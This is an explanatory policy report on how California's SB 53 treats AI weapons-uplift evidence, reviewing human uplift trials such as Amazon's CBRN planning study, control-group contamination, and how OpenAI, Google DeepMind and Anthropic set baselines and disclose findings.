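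So the same generation of models gave novices a large advantage on written problems and a small or uncertain one in the laboratory. This fits the argument of Peppin and colleagues that information is only one part of the work. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. The models might have looked considerably better against a control group without video. Because the study used models from mid-2025, a developer can't use the result to determine how much a model released in late 2026 would add. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

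In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). Five had only the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the control group and three in the model group finished. After a second attempt, the totals rose to three in the control group and four in the model group. A final laboratory test confirmed the product for only two people in the control group and three in the model group.

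A difference of one person means very little. The control group's result is also hard to interpret because specialists helped anyone who got stuck, in either group, which made the baseline much stronger than a novice with only the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the task was too easy to reveal uplift. They recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Such tasks make uplift easier to detect, but whoever picks the task also partly decides how large the uplift can be.

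### Amazon's three groups

Amazon's study matters most for SB 53 because it applied both an absolute test and a relative test to the same model. The participants had some relevant education but no completed degree in the field, except in the nuclear part, which set no minimum education level. They wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks based on scenarios the researchers supplied, but did not carry out any part of the plans.

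The researchers divided the participants in each field into three groups:

| Group | First day, six hours | Second day, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised the plan with the model |
| B | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Did not take part |
| C | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

This design gives two measures of uplift. The first compares group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B, which shows how much the model helps someone starting from nothing. The second compares group A's revised plans with its original ones, which shows how much the model improves an existing plan.

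In the second comparison, part of any improvement could come from the extra day rather than the model. Group A had four more hours and a second look at its work, and no group revised its plans without the model. The first comparison doesn't have this problem, and Amazon required both to show uplift, so extra time alone could not have produced a positive finding.

Two technical experts and two experts on how attackers operate scored each plan without knowing whether a model had helped, and the researchers brought in another expert if the scores were far apart. Staff removed giveaways from the plans, such as a participant's remark that the model had told him something. The participants knew whether they had a model, but they saw it under a false name, so its reputation couldn't affect how much they trusted it.

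### The two thresholds

For the absolute test, experts rated each model-assisted plan as far short of expert level, near it, equal to it, or beyond it. The model passed in a field if at least 10% of the ratings were in the top two categories.

The relative test was much harder to pass. At least one measure of plan quality, such as accuracy or the estimated chance of success, had to improve by 10% of its scale (10 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100%). In both comparisons, the improvement had to be at least this large and statistically significant after a correction for the number of measures.

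| Field | Participants | Model-assisted plans | Rated expert-level or better | Passed the absolute test? | Met the material-uplift rule? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | 90 | 69% | Yes | No |
| Biological | 139 | 94 | 19% | Yes | No |
| Radiological | 120 | 78 | 68% | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear | 135 | 91 | 26% | Yes | No |

Experts gave the plans in the chemical and radiological rows almost the same grade, but only the radiological plans met the rule for material uplift. If a developer had to apply SB 53 to these results alone, the absolute reading would treat the model's help as expert-level in all four fields, while the relative and combined readings would do so only for the radiological field. Amazon's researchers drew a similar conclusion, calling expert-level instruction "a baseline capability, not a differentiator".

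Amazon's researchers reported the expert-level share only for plans written with the model. The study therefore doesn't establish that the chemical advice was excellent but no better than a search engine, though that may be true. Public tools were nearly as good if experts would have put 65% of the control group's chemical plans in the expert-level categories, but if the figure would have been 20%, the model made a large difference that the relative test didn't detect. The study would be much more useful for interpreting SB 53 if it had included the control group's share.

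The absolute test was also easy to pass because its threshold was only 10%. With a threshold of 50%, the biological and nuclear plans would have failed it, and the two tests would have disagreed only about the chemical plans. SB 53 doesn't specify how often a model's help must reach expert level, and a model that gives expert help one time in five could still be dangerous. But experts judged the biological plans to be below expert level in about four-fifths of their ratings.

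Another difficulty with the grade is that the experts were meant to judge the model's instruction, but they read a plan that a novice had written with its help, so the novice's own ability could raise or lower the grade. The paper also describes the percentages as shares of plans in one place and shares of conversations in another. There were 353 model-assisted plans but 6,829 conversations, so the two are not equivalent.

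A model that fails the relative test may still have added something. A 9-point rise in the estimated chance of a mass-casualty attack would have fallen below Amazon's threshold but would matter a great deal under SB 53. In the second comparison, the chemical plans improved somewhat in how an attacker would operate, but not in the science. In at least one field, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, so a model can help people with one kind of planning and hinder them with the other.

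It is also unclear whether the radiological result met Amazon's rule, which required uplift in both comparisons. The written account mentions significant uplift only for people who started from nothing.

Amazon also tested whether the plans were reliable enough to work, which its safety framework also requires. Experts estimated each plan's chance of success, and the researchers checked whether the average was higher than the rate at which real plots had got that far. Only the radiological plans passed both parts of this test. But the historical record for that field contained just 42 plots, few of which had made much progress, so the threshold was low. A comparison with past plots also can't isolate the model's contribution, since the control group's plans might have passed the same test.

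### How far to trust the result

The study's text gives 527 participants, but the groups in its table add up to 531. A difference of four can't change the overall findings, but the study relies on careful counting, so it would be good to know what caused the discrepancy.

The plans' scores are forecasts, because experts judged how likely each plan was to work by reading it. Such forecasts can be far off. Before Hong and colleagues' trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish, but fewer than 7% of each group did. The researchers at Amazon accept that this limitation will remain, because nobody can ethically test the plans.

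Amazon also ran the study of its own model, with co-authors from an outside company, Nemesys Insights, and chose the thresholds in discussion with experts. A company has an interest in finding that its model falls below the thresholds, and a rule with three separate conditions for material uplift makes that finding more likely. Amazon still published a result showing that its model exceeded the thresholds in the radiological field. It then retrained the model, changed its filters, and reported that the new version no longer exceeded them. The figures in the table therefore describe a version that the public never used, although SB 53 can cover risk from a model that only its developer has used.

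### When AI gets into the control group

A control group is no longer a no-AI baseline once its members use AI, which they can easily do by accident because search results contain AI summaries.

Suppose 20% of novices can repair a mower with ordinary search and 50% can with a chatbot, so the chatbot's uplift is 30 points. Now suppose that 30 of every 100 people in the control group read AI summaries that are as good as the chatbot. On average, 15 of those 30 will succeed, along with 14 of the other 70, so the control group's success rate rises to 29%. The measured uplift falls to 21 points although the chatbot is as useful as before, so this kind of contamination makes a model look safer than it is.

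The studies varied in how they dealt with it:

| Study | How it kept AI out of the control group | What might have got through |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Firewalls blocked AI websites and AI summaries in search results | Four of the 76 admitted using AI at least once, and seven gave no answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | Participants searched with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries, and the study's platform logged its own models' use | AI on other websites or devices |
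| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Observers watched participants, who were limited to non-AI sources | The paper describes no technical block |
| Amazon's study | Participants had a "traditional search engine" | The paper mentions no block on AI summaries |

Hong and colleagues took the most precautions against cheating. Their precautions included telling participants not to study the tasks at home, and their conclusions stayed the same when they excluded the four people who admitted using AI. Zhang and colleagues couldn't rule out cheating, but most of the people doing their written tasks were on-site staff who were paid by the hour and earned nothing extra for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat.

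Amazon's wording is less clear, though "traditional" may mean that the search engine showed no AI summaries. If it did show them, the control groups had some AI help, and the study may have underestimated uplift in the three fields that didn't meet the rule. This matters more for a finding of no material uplift than for the radiological finding, because AI help in the control group would only have made uplift harder to detect.

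*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such evaluations, lists these risks and adds that participants may use AI after hours. It describes one remedy, which Anthropic has used, of limiting the control group to "2023 level online resources". This removes most AI from the baseline, but it also removes newer manuals that SB 53's exclusion would count as public sources. Firewalls remove too little, because they can block a chatbot but not a web page written with one.

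For SB 53, the best control group would probably have access to every current public source except foundation models, which is close to what Hong and colleagues provided. A company that wants to know what its model adds to people's lives today might reasonably leave the AI summaries in, but that answers a different question, so it should report the two results separately.

Differences like these also make it hard to compare one trial with another. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on such studies and documented emerging solutions, including shared libraries of standard tasks and evaluation systems with numbered versions. With both, a second team could repeat a trial using the same tasks and the same version of the evaluation system, although the rest of the internet would still change between trials.

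### Why a trial can't settle "substantially similar form"

An uplift trial measures what people achieve, while SB 53's exclusion depends on whether the chatbot's information is also available from a public source. If a public manual contains every step, the exclusion can apply even though the chatbot helps novices a great deal. A trial can also find no uplift when the exclusion doesn't apply. For example, a chatbot might reveal an unpublished trick for freeing a seized engine, but the novices might all strip the bolts before they get to use it.

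So a developer can't use Hong and colleagues' result to argue that the models' advice was public. The large effect that Zhang and colleagues found also doesn't show that the models revealed anything new. If anything, their task with the supplied paper suggests that a model can produce a great deal of uplift from material already in print.

If "materially contributes" calls for a counterfactual, a trial is better evidence on whether a model materially contributes to harm, but only for people like its participants. SB 53's weapons clause covers help to anyone, but Amazon's study had no specialists, and its chemical, biological and radiological parts also left out complete beginners.

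Trials can still help with the exclusion indirectly. Hong and colleagues recorded participants' searches as well as their conversations with models. A developer with such records could check whether anyone in the control group found a page containing the same instructions that a model gave another participant. That page would be good evidence of a public source, particularly if a novice found it in about an hour. If nobody found one, that would be much weaker evidence that no public source exists, because 76 novices can easily miss a page.

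Somebody would then have to compare the page with the model's answer, and using another AI model would be convenient. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, a preprint by Mahato (2026), gives some reason for caution. Mahato tested whether three families of AI models could reliably judge what information remained in answers to biology questions after someone had edited them. None met the standards he had set beforehand. In a later experiment, they were better at noticing edits when they judged one criterion at a time and chose from a few ordered grades. This is one researcher's work and it didn't compare answers with public documents, so it doesn't show that an automated comparison under SB 53 would fail. But a developer that relies on one should first check it against specialists' judgments, using pairs of documents whose differences are known.

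## How developers choose the baseline and who can challenge it

Amazon chose the thresholds for its own trial, and SB 53 leaves every large frontier developer to choose its own too. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The section doesn't mention baselines, search engines or control groups. The developer is therefore the first to choose a baseline, and it does so in its own framework, sometimes in a single phrase or footnote.

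The developer must also follow the framework it publishes, so a precise baseline carries more legal risk than a vague one. If a company promises to compare its model with the tools people had in a certain year, it violates its framework by giving the control group newer tools. A company that promises only to look for "significant" help has much more freedom to choose the comparison.

### Legal frameworks and voluntary policies

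Anthropic and OpenAI each have two safety documents, only one of which is for SB 53. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect what the company thinks best practices should be, even where they differ from the law.

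OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, to cover SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks. Google DeepMind instead has a single framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, tentatively welcomes the single framework and describes separate compliance documents as unnecessary.

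The only framework SB 53 requires a developer to follow is the one it publishes under the act. A company could put a strict baseline in its voluntary policy and a looser one in its SB 53 framework. Ignoring the voluntary policy wouldn't by itself break the law, but lying about it might, because the act bans false statements about a developer's "management of catastrophic risk".

Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as competition intensifies. That protection may be needed, since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the leading companies were retreating from earlier commitments. It is weaker, however, for practices outside the legal framework.

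### What companies compare their models with

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers and puts its main baseline in the second. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's voluntary policy, describes the policy's CB-1 threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons.

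| Threshold | What the model is compared with | Date of the baseline | Assumed user | Can a rival's release relax it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | "Unlimited access" to baseline tools | 2021 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Not under this framework |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | A world without generative AI | None given | People or groups with low to medium resources | Not the threshold, but it can make release easier |
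| Anthropic, CB-1 | Nothing named in the threshold | None given | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Not mentioned in the threshold |

Meta, Microsoft and xAI also have frameworks, which are listed in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All three frameworks had capability thresholds when METR compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and xAI relied heavily on benchmark scores. A benchmark can work like the fixed grade on the absolute reading, because a model passes or fails without a control group. The company must still choose the pass mark, and might base it on how experts or novices score.

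The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The grades cover each framework as a whole, so they don't show which developer has the best baseline.

### OpenAI's 2021 baseline

OpenAI still uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", relative to those tools, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the same test from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), so the company carried its baseline over into its SB 53 document.

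Limiting the baseline to 2021 tools weakens it and so raises a new model's uplift, but assuming "unlimited access" to those tools lowers the uplift, since few novices can use every paid database and specialist manual. The baseline also includes some AI, because OpenAI's early language model GPT-3 was already available in 2021, though it was far weaker than current models.

The fixed date also leaves out newer manuals that SB 53's exclusion would count. A chatbot that repeats a mower guide from 2024 might fit two of OpenAI's tiers at once, because Tier 1 has no fixed date. That tier covers models with a minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines".

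OpenAI's examples of Tier 2 help come close to the combined reading. In them, the model gives information like what a specialist would give in conversation, which a non-specialist would struggle to find on the open internet or in manuals. OpenAI puts step-by-step guidance with specific parameters in Tier 1, although some of that guidance could be expert-level on the absolute reading.

Tier 2 covers only help for novices, so it is also narrower than SB 53's weapons clause, which covers help to anyone. Tier 3 covers help for experts who develop a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that can do the whole job through connected equipment. Helping an expert with a known weapon therefore seems to fall under Tier 1, which includes lowering barriers for experts.

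Tier 2 also leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI says that nuclear weapons require classified knowledge and materials that are hard to get, and that it is still working out how to assess both kinds of threat. This explanation is much weaker for radiological weapons, the only field in which Amazon's researchers found material uplift from their model. OpenAI could still report such a risk, because it bases its conclusions on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. But that flexibility would also make it harder to prove that the company had misapplied its own threshold.

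### Google's two comparisons

Google DeepMind first considers whether a model would give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. It defines "additional" in a footnote as relative to a baseline without generative AI.

If the model reaches that level, Google assesses the risk that would remain with safeguards in place, and may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have weaker protections. If they do, it regards the marginal risk of releasing its own model as likely low. A rival's release therefore can't change whether Google's model has reached that level, but it can make Google more willing to release the model and can justify weaker security for the model's weights.

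Google treats rival models as one factor among several in deciding whether to release a model, and SB 53 sets no release standard that would forbid this. The slippery slope that critics of marginal risk describe is still possible, but Google's approach at least separates whether a model has reached the threshold from whether its release is acceptable. If its model reached the threshold, Google could disclose that and then explain why it considered release acceptable.

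Google's first comparison fits SB 53's exclusion better than OpenAI's does, because Google's baseline is undated and can include recently published manuals. The fit isn't exact, because generative AI and foundation models are different categories. A narrow program that generates designs for mower parts is generative AI, but SB 53 might let a developer cite it as a public source.

OpenAI also has a provision about rivals, in its 2025 Preparedness Framework rather than its SB 53 framework. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the provision may change.

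### A finding about Claude Mythos Preview

A model meets Anthropic's CB-1 threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. The threshold doesn't specify what to compare that help against, so the baseline depends on how Anthropic tests the model. For example, the company has used a control group limited to online resources from 2023.

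According to *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed CB-1, partly because its specific, actionable information "saves even experts substantial time".

This is relative evidence, because an expert can't judge how much time an answer saves without considering how long the work would otherwise take. But the threshold concerns different people. Help that saves an expert time will often help a beginner even more, though not always. The engineer at the mower factory could save hours with a terse explanation that a novice can't use.

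The evidence could also be weaker if the control group already had the relevant papers, and it doesn't settle whether SB 53's exclusion applies.

"Likely crossed" is a cautious finding, and OpenAI has reached similar ones. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in 2025, it applied the safeguards for its High biological and chemical threshold without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Its SB 53 framework describes the same practice when it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. This lets a company add safeguards before it has determined how much uplift the model provides. But disclosing only that it couldn't rule out a threshold gives the state less information than a measured result would.

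Google had not reported a similar finding by July 2026. Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that the company had not reached a critical capability level. The two companies' thresholds measure different things, so this doesn't show that Google's models were less dangerous than Anthropic's. Anthropic's CB-1 concerns significant help to people with basic training, while Google's level depends on additional expected harm at a severe scale. The GovAI reviewer complained that Google doesn't explain how it distinguishes severe harm from significant harm, so outsiders can't easily compare the two findings.

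### What a developer must disclose about an exclusion

Suppose SB 53 treated mower repair as it treats weapons. A large developer's chatbot gives a 30-step engine repair procedure that nobody has published as a whole. The company finds nearly every step in one manual or another, decides that the information is public, and reports no catastrophic risk. An independent mechanic disagrees because he thinks no novice could have assembled the steps.

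By the time the company deploys the model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and of any other steps it took under its framework. It may include these summaries in a system card, the document that AI companies often publish with a new model.

The act doesn't expressly require the company to mention the public-information exclusion. The company might write only that it "assessed repair assistance and found no catastrophic risk". The mechanic couldn't tell from this whether the company thought the answers were poor, found no uplift in a trial, or discounted good answers because it considered them public. A court might decide that such a brief statement doesn't summarise the result, but the act doesn't specify how much detail a summary needs.

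The company might also argue that it had no assessment to summarise because it excluded the risk at the start. That argument is weak if its staff spent weeks grading the answers and searching for public copies. It is stronger if the framework never called for assessing that kind of help, since the report covers only assessments the company carries out under its framework. A narrow definition in the framework can therefore keep that kind of help out of every later report.

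A developer could also redact details of its baseline, because SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. An outside reader would have no way to check the redacted material.

### When a statement is false or misleading

SB 53 bans developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. An error is probably material if it would matter to someone judging the risk.

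The company in the example could describe its decision in several ways:

- "Each step appears in a public source, so we applied the exclusion." If this is true, the statement is hard to call misleading even if the company's interpretation is wrong, because a reader can see the interpretation and disagree with it.
- "Everything our model provides is already public." A reader would probably take this to mean that the procedure itself is available. If only the separate steps are, the statement could be misleading.
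- "Our model gives novices no meaningful uplift." This would be false if the company's own trial had found a large improvement. It could be misleading if the control group had also used a chatbot and the company didn't mention it.

The choice of baseline will often be material. In an earlier example, one model's uplift was 28 percentage points when the baseline excluded other AI and 3 points when the baseline included it. A company that reports only the 3 points, without explaining that the baseline included other AI, omits the most important fact.

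### What the good-faith defence protects

A false or misleading statement doesn't break the rule if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. If the developer honestly believed that the procedure was public but never searched for a copy, a court could still find the belief unreasonable. The defence would be stronger if the developer had searched, recorded the search, asked specialists to compare the sources, and applied the same interpretation to its earlier models.

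The defence matters for this dispute because many of the terms are undefined. A developer that openly adopts the fact-by-fact interpretation can argue that lawyers reasonably disagree about "substantially similar form". That argument would be harder to make if the developer used a different interpretation when criticising a rival's model.

The defence applies only to the ban on false and misleading statements. It doesn't excuse a company that fails to publish a required summary or breaks its own framework. If a company reasonably but wrongly decided that it had no catastrophic risk to report, and so left out an assessment that the act required, the defence would protect its published statements but might not excuse the omission.

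Legislators added this defence in the September 2025 amendments. The California Assembly's analysis lists it alongside a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million, another concession to the bill's opponents.

### The Attorney General's options

Large developers face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The enacted bill lists four grounds: failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow their own framework. Since a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million, the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of its revenue. The Attorney General could seek more for several violations, but the act has no rule for counting them when a company repeats the same misleading sentence in reports on five models.

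Choosing a bad baseline isn't itself one of the four grounds. To challenge a baseline, the Attorney General would have to show that the company departed from it, misled people about it, or used it to leave out something the act required. The last of these is the most likely to require a court to interpret "expert-level assistance", because the court would have to decide what the company should have assessed.

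OpenAI's wording shows how the second and fourth grounds might work. If OpenAI gave a control group 2026 chatbots and then announced that its model hadn't reached Tier 2, it would have used a different baseline from the one it published. The Attorney General could point to the words "tools available in 2021". A similar case would be much harder to make against a company that promised only to look for "significant" help.

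The mechanic could write to the Attorney General or publish a critique, but he couldn't sue the company for these penalties himself. The companies' frameworks don't give outsiders a right of appeal either. OpenAI says it "may" seek outside views, and the GovAI reviewer found that Google doesn't explain when it would involve external experts or who inside the company can block a release.

### Incident reports

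California's Office of Emergency Services must set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). This reporting channel wouldn't help the mechanic before any harm occurred, because a disagreement about a baseline is not an incident. The September 2025 amendments also limited some kinds of incident to cases that cause harm.

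The baseline could still matter after a disaster. A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk, but if it had decided that the public-information exclusion covered the risk, it might argue that it had no duty to report the harm. That argument would look very bad after dozens of deaths, and the Attorney General could dispute it, but it follows from the developer's reading of the definition.

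From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish annual reports on incidents. DLA Piper notes that the information will be anonymised and combined, so readers probably won't be able to tell which company's baseline missed a danger.

### What employees can report

The people who ran the tests are often best placed to challenge a baseline, because they know which tools the control group had, what the graders wrote, and whether anyone tried a second baseline and dropped it from the report.

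Protected employees can report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explainer. They need reasonable cause to believe either that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, or that SB 53 has been violated. They don't have to prove that the belief is correct.

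When the dispute is over whether information was public, an employee is safer reporting a violation than a danger. If she reports a danger, the company can reply that the information was public and the risk was therefore not catastrophic. If she reports that the company misdescribed its control group, she would need to show that the statement was misleading and that the misdescription was important, but she wouldn't have to settle whether the model could contribute to a mass-casualty attack.

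### Changing the baseline later

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If OpenAI changed its baseline from the tools available in 2021 to those available in 2026, that would almost certainly be a material change, because it could turn a finding of meaningful help into one of minimal advantage. But nobody outside the company has to approve the justification.

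At OpenAI, several executives and a safety advisory group can propose changes to the company's SB 53 framework. The legal department oversees the process and decides with others which updates are necessary. Important updates go to two boards or their committees. Companies can revise their thresholds quickly. Google DeepMind published four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

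California's Department of Technology reviews three of SB 53's definitions each year, but "catastrophic risk" isn't one of them. The department could therefore suggest changing which companies the law covers without considering what their models' help should be compared with. The Legislature would have to amend the act to set a common baseline.

### If Congress sets the rules

A federal law could pre-empt (replace) California's disclosure duties. Anthropic supports a federal transparency law that would require companies to publish frameworks and system cards without prescribing particular technical methods. Such a law could let companies choose the baseline, as SB 53 does.

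In a policy proposal, Anthropic argued that Congress should pre-empt state law only if the federal rules are at least as rigorous as the strongest measures in the proposal. Even then, pre-emption would cover only particular functions, such as testing for catastrophic risks and closely related reporting. SB 53's baseline matters most for those functions, so even this limited pre-emption could make the meaning of "expert-level assistance" much less important.

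DLA Piper explains that developers can sometimes meet SB 53's incident-reporting duties by following federal laws or guidelines instead. If the federal rules defined weapons assistance differently, a developer might use one baseline for its California framework and another for its incident reports.
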